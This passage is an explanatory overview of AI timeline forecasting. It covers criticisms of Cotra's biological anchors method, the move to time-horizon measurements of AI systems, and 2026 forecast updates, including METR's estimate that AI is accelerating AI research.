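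Others think the method was unsound from the start. *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* argues that multiplying rough guesses works only when each guess is close to the truth. If one guess has no connection to reality, averaging it with others does not help. One of Cotra's anchors, for example, was the computation done by all animals throughout evolution, more than 90 percent of which came from nematode worms. The post agrees with Yudkowsky, who argued in 2021 that such numbers could not ground a forecast in reality. A commenter replied that Cotra's forecast was wrong but that this did not undermine her method.

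Shor's test at least compared a brain with an actual learning program. According to a reader quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*, most of the evidence behind Cotra's own estimate of how machines compare with brains did not come from such comparisons. It included comparisons of dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves, which would have given much the same answer 20 years earlier or later.

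Forecasters now rely mostly on measurements of AI systems. One common measure is the time horizon, which is how long a task takes a human expert when a model can complete it about half the time. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon for software tasks would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, a model had reached about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called her forecast much too conservative. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, use time horizons, the speed-up that AI gives programmers, and AI companies' revenue to estimate how much effective compute automating coding would take.

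In November 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that progress at the AI company Anthropic was about twice as fast as before, and that AI was causing most of the acceleration. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, wrote that a naive extrapolation of this trend would lead to superintelligence within a year. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, also gave METR's estimate more weight than any other evidence. They expect that in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down, AI will probably be able to replace the best human AI researchers. They put the chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent.
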